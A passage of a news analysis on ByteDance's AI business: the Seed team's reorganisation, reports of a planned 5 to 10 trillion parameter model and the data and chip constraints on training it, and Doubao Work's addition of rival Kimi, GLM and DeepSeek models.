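The change gives office work a separate department, so Doubao Work's customers no longer depend on a team that also has to serve users of a free chat app. ByteDance also put its coding research under Guo Daya, a leading DeepSeek researcher whom Zhang had personally recruited. Managers have been trying to stop several Seed teams from competing on the same problem. According to 钛媒体, the four new departments were to report to Wu Yonghui, Seed's head. Liang's letter of 8 December then named Liang as head of Seed's model department, with Wu reporting to him.

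Zhang told Seed's staff that coding was also a reason for combining Volcano Engine, Feishu and Doubao in July. He believed ByteDance could build an advantage in computing power and data only by pooling their resources. But he warned the researchers against following coding too closely, because he saw larger opportunities elsewhere.

### Five trillion parameters, or ten?

Zhu confirmed in December that ByteDance's next model would have significantly more parameters, but gave no figure. The figures in circulation come from two reports in August.

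On 6 August 陈 and 高 reported that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. Someone close to Seed compared the plan to a gamble. A day later the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was already training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026) relays the story, citing three people with knowledge of the project, and adds that ByteDance would decide the exact size later. 智东西 published its own account that day without a response from ByteDance.

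Either model would be far larger than Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, or Qwen 3.8 Max, at 2.4 trillion. Industry estimates put Anthropic's Fable 5 at about 5 trillion and Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion, though Anthropic publishes neither number. Pre-training usually takes three to six months, so if it had begun by early August, it would end between November and early February. Post-training would follow, so the model's absence in early December does not mean it has failed.

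A model this large also needs enough training data to be good, and 钛媒体 asks where ByteDance would find it. It cites DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which found that a larger model needs correspondingly more training text. The usual rule of thumb from that paper is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 200 trillion tokens for 10 trillion parameters. The rule fits today's largest models only roughly, because many of them use just part of the network for each token.

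Zhu, repeating an industry guess, said leading American labs may use 200 trillion tokens of data, several times as much as Chinese companies. At least half may be synthetic, meaning written by models. Zhu said that producing 100 trillion good synthetic tokens could require a model to process 1,000 trillion. The Doubao models process that many in under six days, so the amount is within ByteDance's reach. But much of their daily traffic is text they only read, which takes less computing than generating text, and ByteDance needs its chips to serve customers.

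So chips are also a constraint. Zhu said ByteDance pre-trained Seed-OSS on Chinese chips and will use them for larger models. He also pointed to ByteDance's MegaScale training system. According to 钛媒体, it gets more than 55% of its chips' theoretical computing power, at least 1.3 times as much as the main open-source alternative.

Seedance, ByteDance's video model, gives the company some reason to believe that a very large language model will succeed. But Seedance's core research team had only a little over ten people, and video models are easier to run on ordinary chips. A giant language model requires far more data, as well as cooperation between many departments, so Seedance's success is weak evidence that such a model would succeed.

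### Rival models inside Doubao Work

On 29 October ByteDance began offering business customers Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash inside Doubao Work. *豆包工作开放企业第三方模型调用能力，首批接入 Kimi、GLM、DeepSeek，调用按用量扣减 AI 点数* (李, 2026) reports that ByteDance turned the models on by default. Customers need no contract with Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek, because ByteDance deducts usage from their existing AI points. Administrators can decide which employees may use which model.

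On 12 November, ByteDance extended the choice of models to other users and began showing each model's multiplier, which determines how quickly it uses up a subscriber's allowance, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包工作接入Kimi、GLM和DeepSeek模型，不同模型按倍率消耗额度* (2026). The same task uses roughly twice as much of the allowance on a model with twice the multiplier. ByteDance temporarily lowered the multipliers for its own Doubao 2.1 Lite and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, promoting a competitor's cheap model alongside its own.

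A company that prefers Kimi for writing code can now use it without taking its work to Tencent's WorkBuddy or Alibaba's Qwen Office. Its files stay in Feishu, and its payments still go to ByteDance. 爱范儿's *刚刚，豆包工作官宣接入 Kimi、DeepSeek，AI 模型自由来了* (2026) argues that customers will care about the range of models and the cost of using them, as well as the strength of any one model.

Adding rivals' models is also a concession, though a smaller one than it may seem. ByteDance would have had less reason to add Kimi and GLM if Doubao were the best choice for every task. But offering a choice of models is becoming normal for office agents, including those whose owners have good models of their own. Volcano Engine was already selling rivals' models in its coding plans in June, and WorkBuddy runs on many developers' models too. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may be included mainly because it is cheap.

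ByteDance presumably has to pay Moonshot to use Kimi, or at least forgo the higher margin it could earn on its own model. The ban on distillation also prevents Seed from training on what Kimi writes for Doubao Work's users, so ByteDance would learn less from those tasks than if Doubao had done them.

ByteDance has not published how customers divide their points among the models. Business customers had been able to use the outside models for nearly three weeks when ByteDance announced Doubao Work's 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue, so that figure may partly reflect demand for those models rather than Doubao's own. If customers spend most of their points on Kimi and GLM for difficult work, they are staying for Feishu and the agent's tools, and a rival with equally good tools could win them over.
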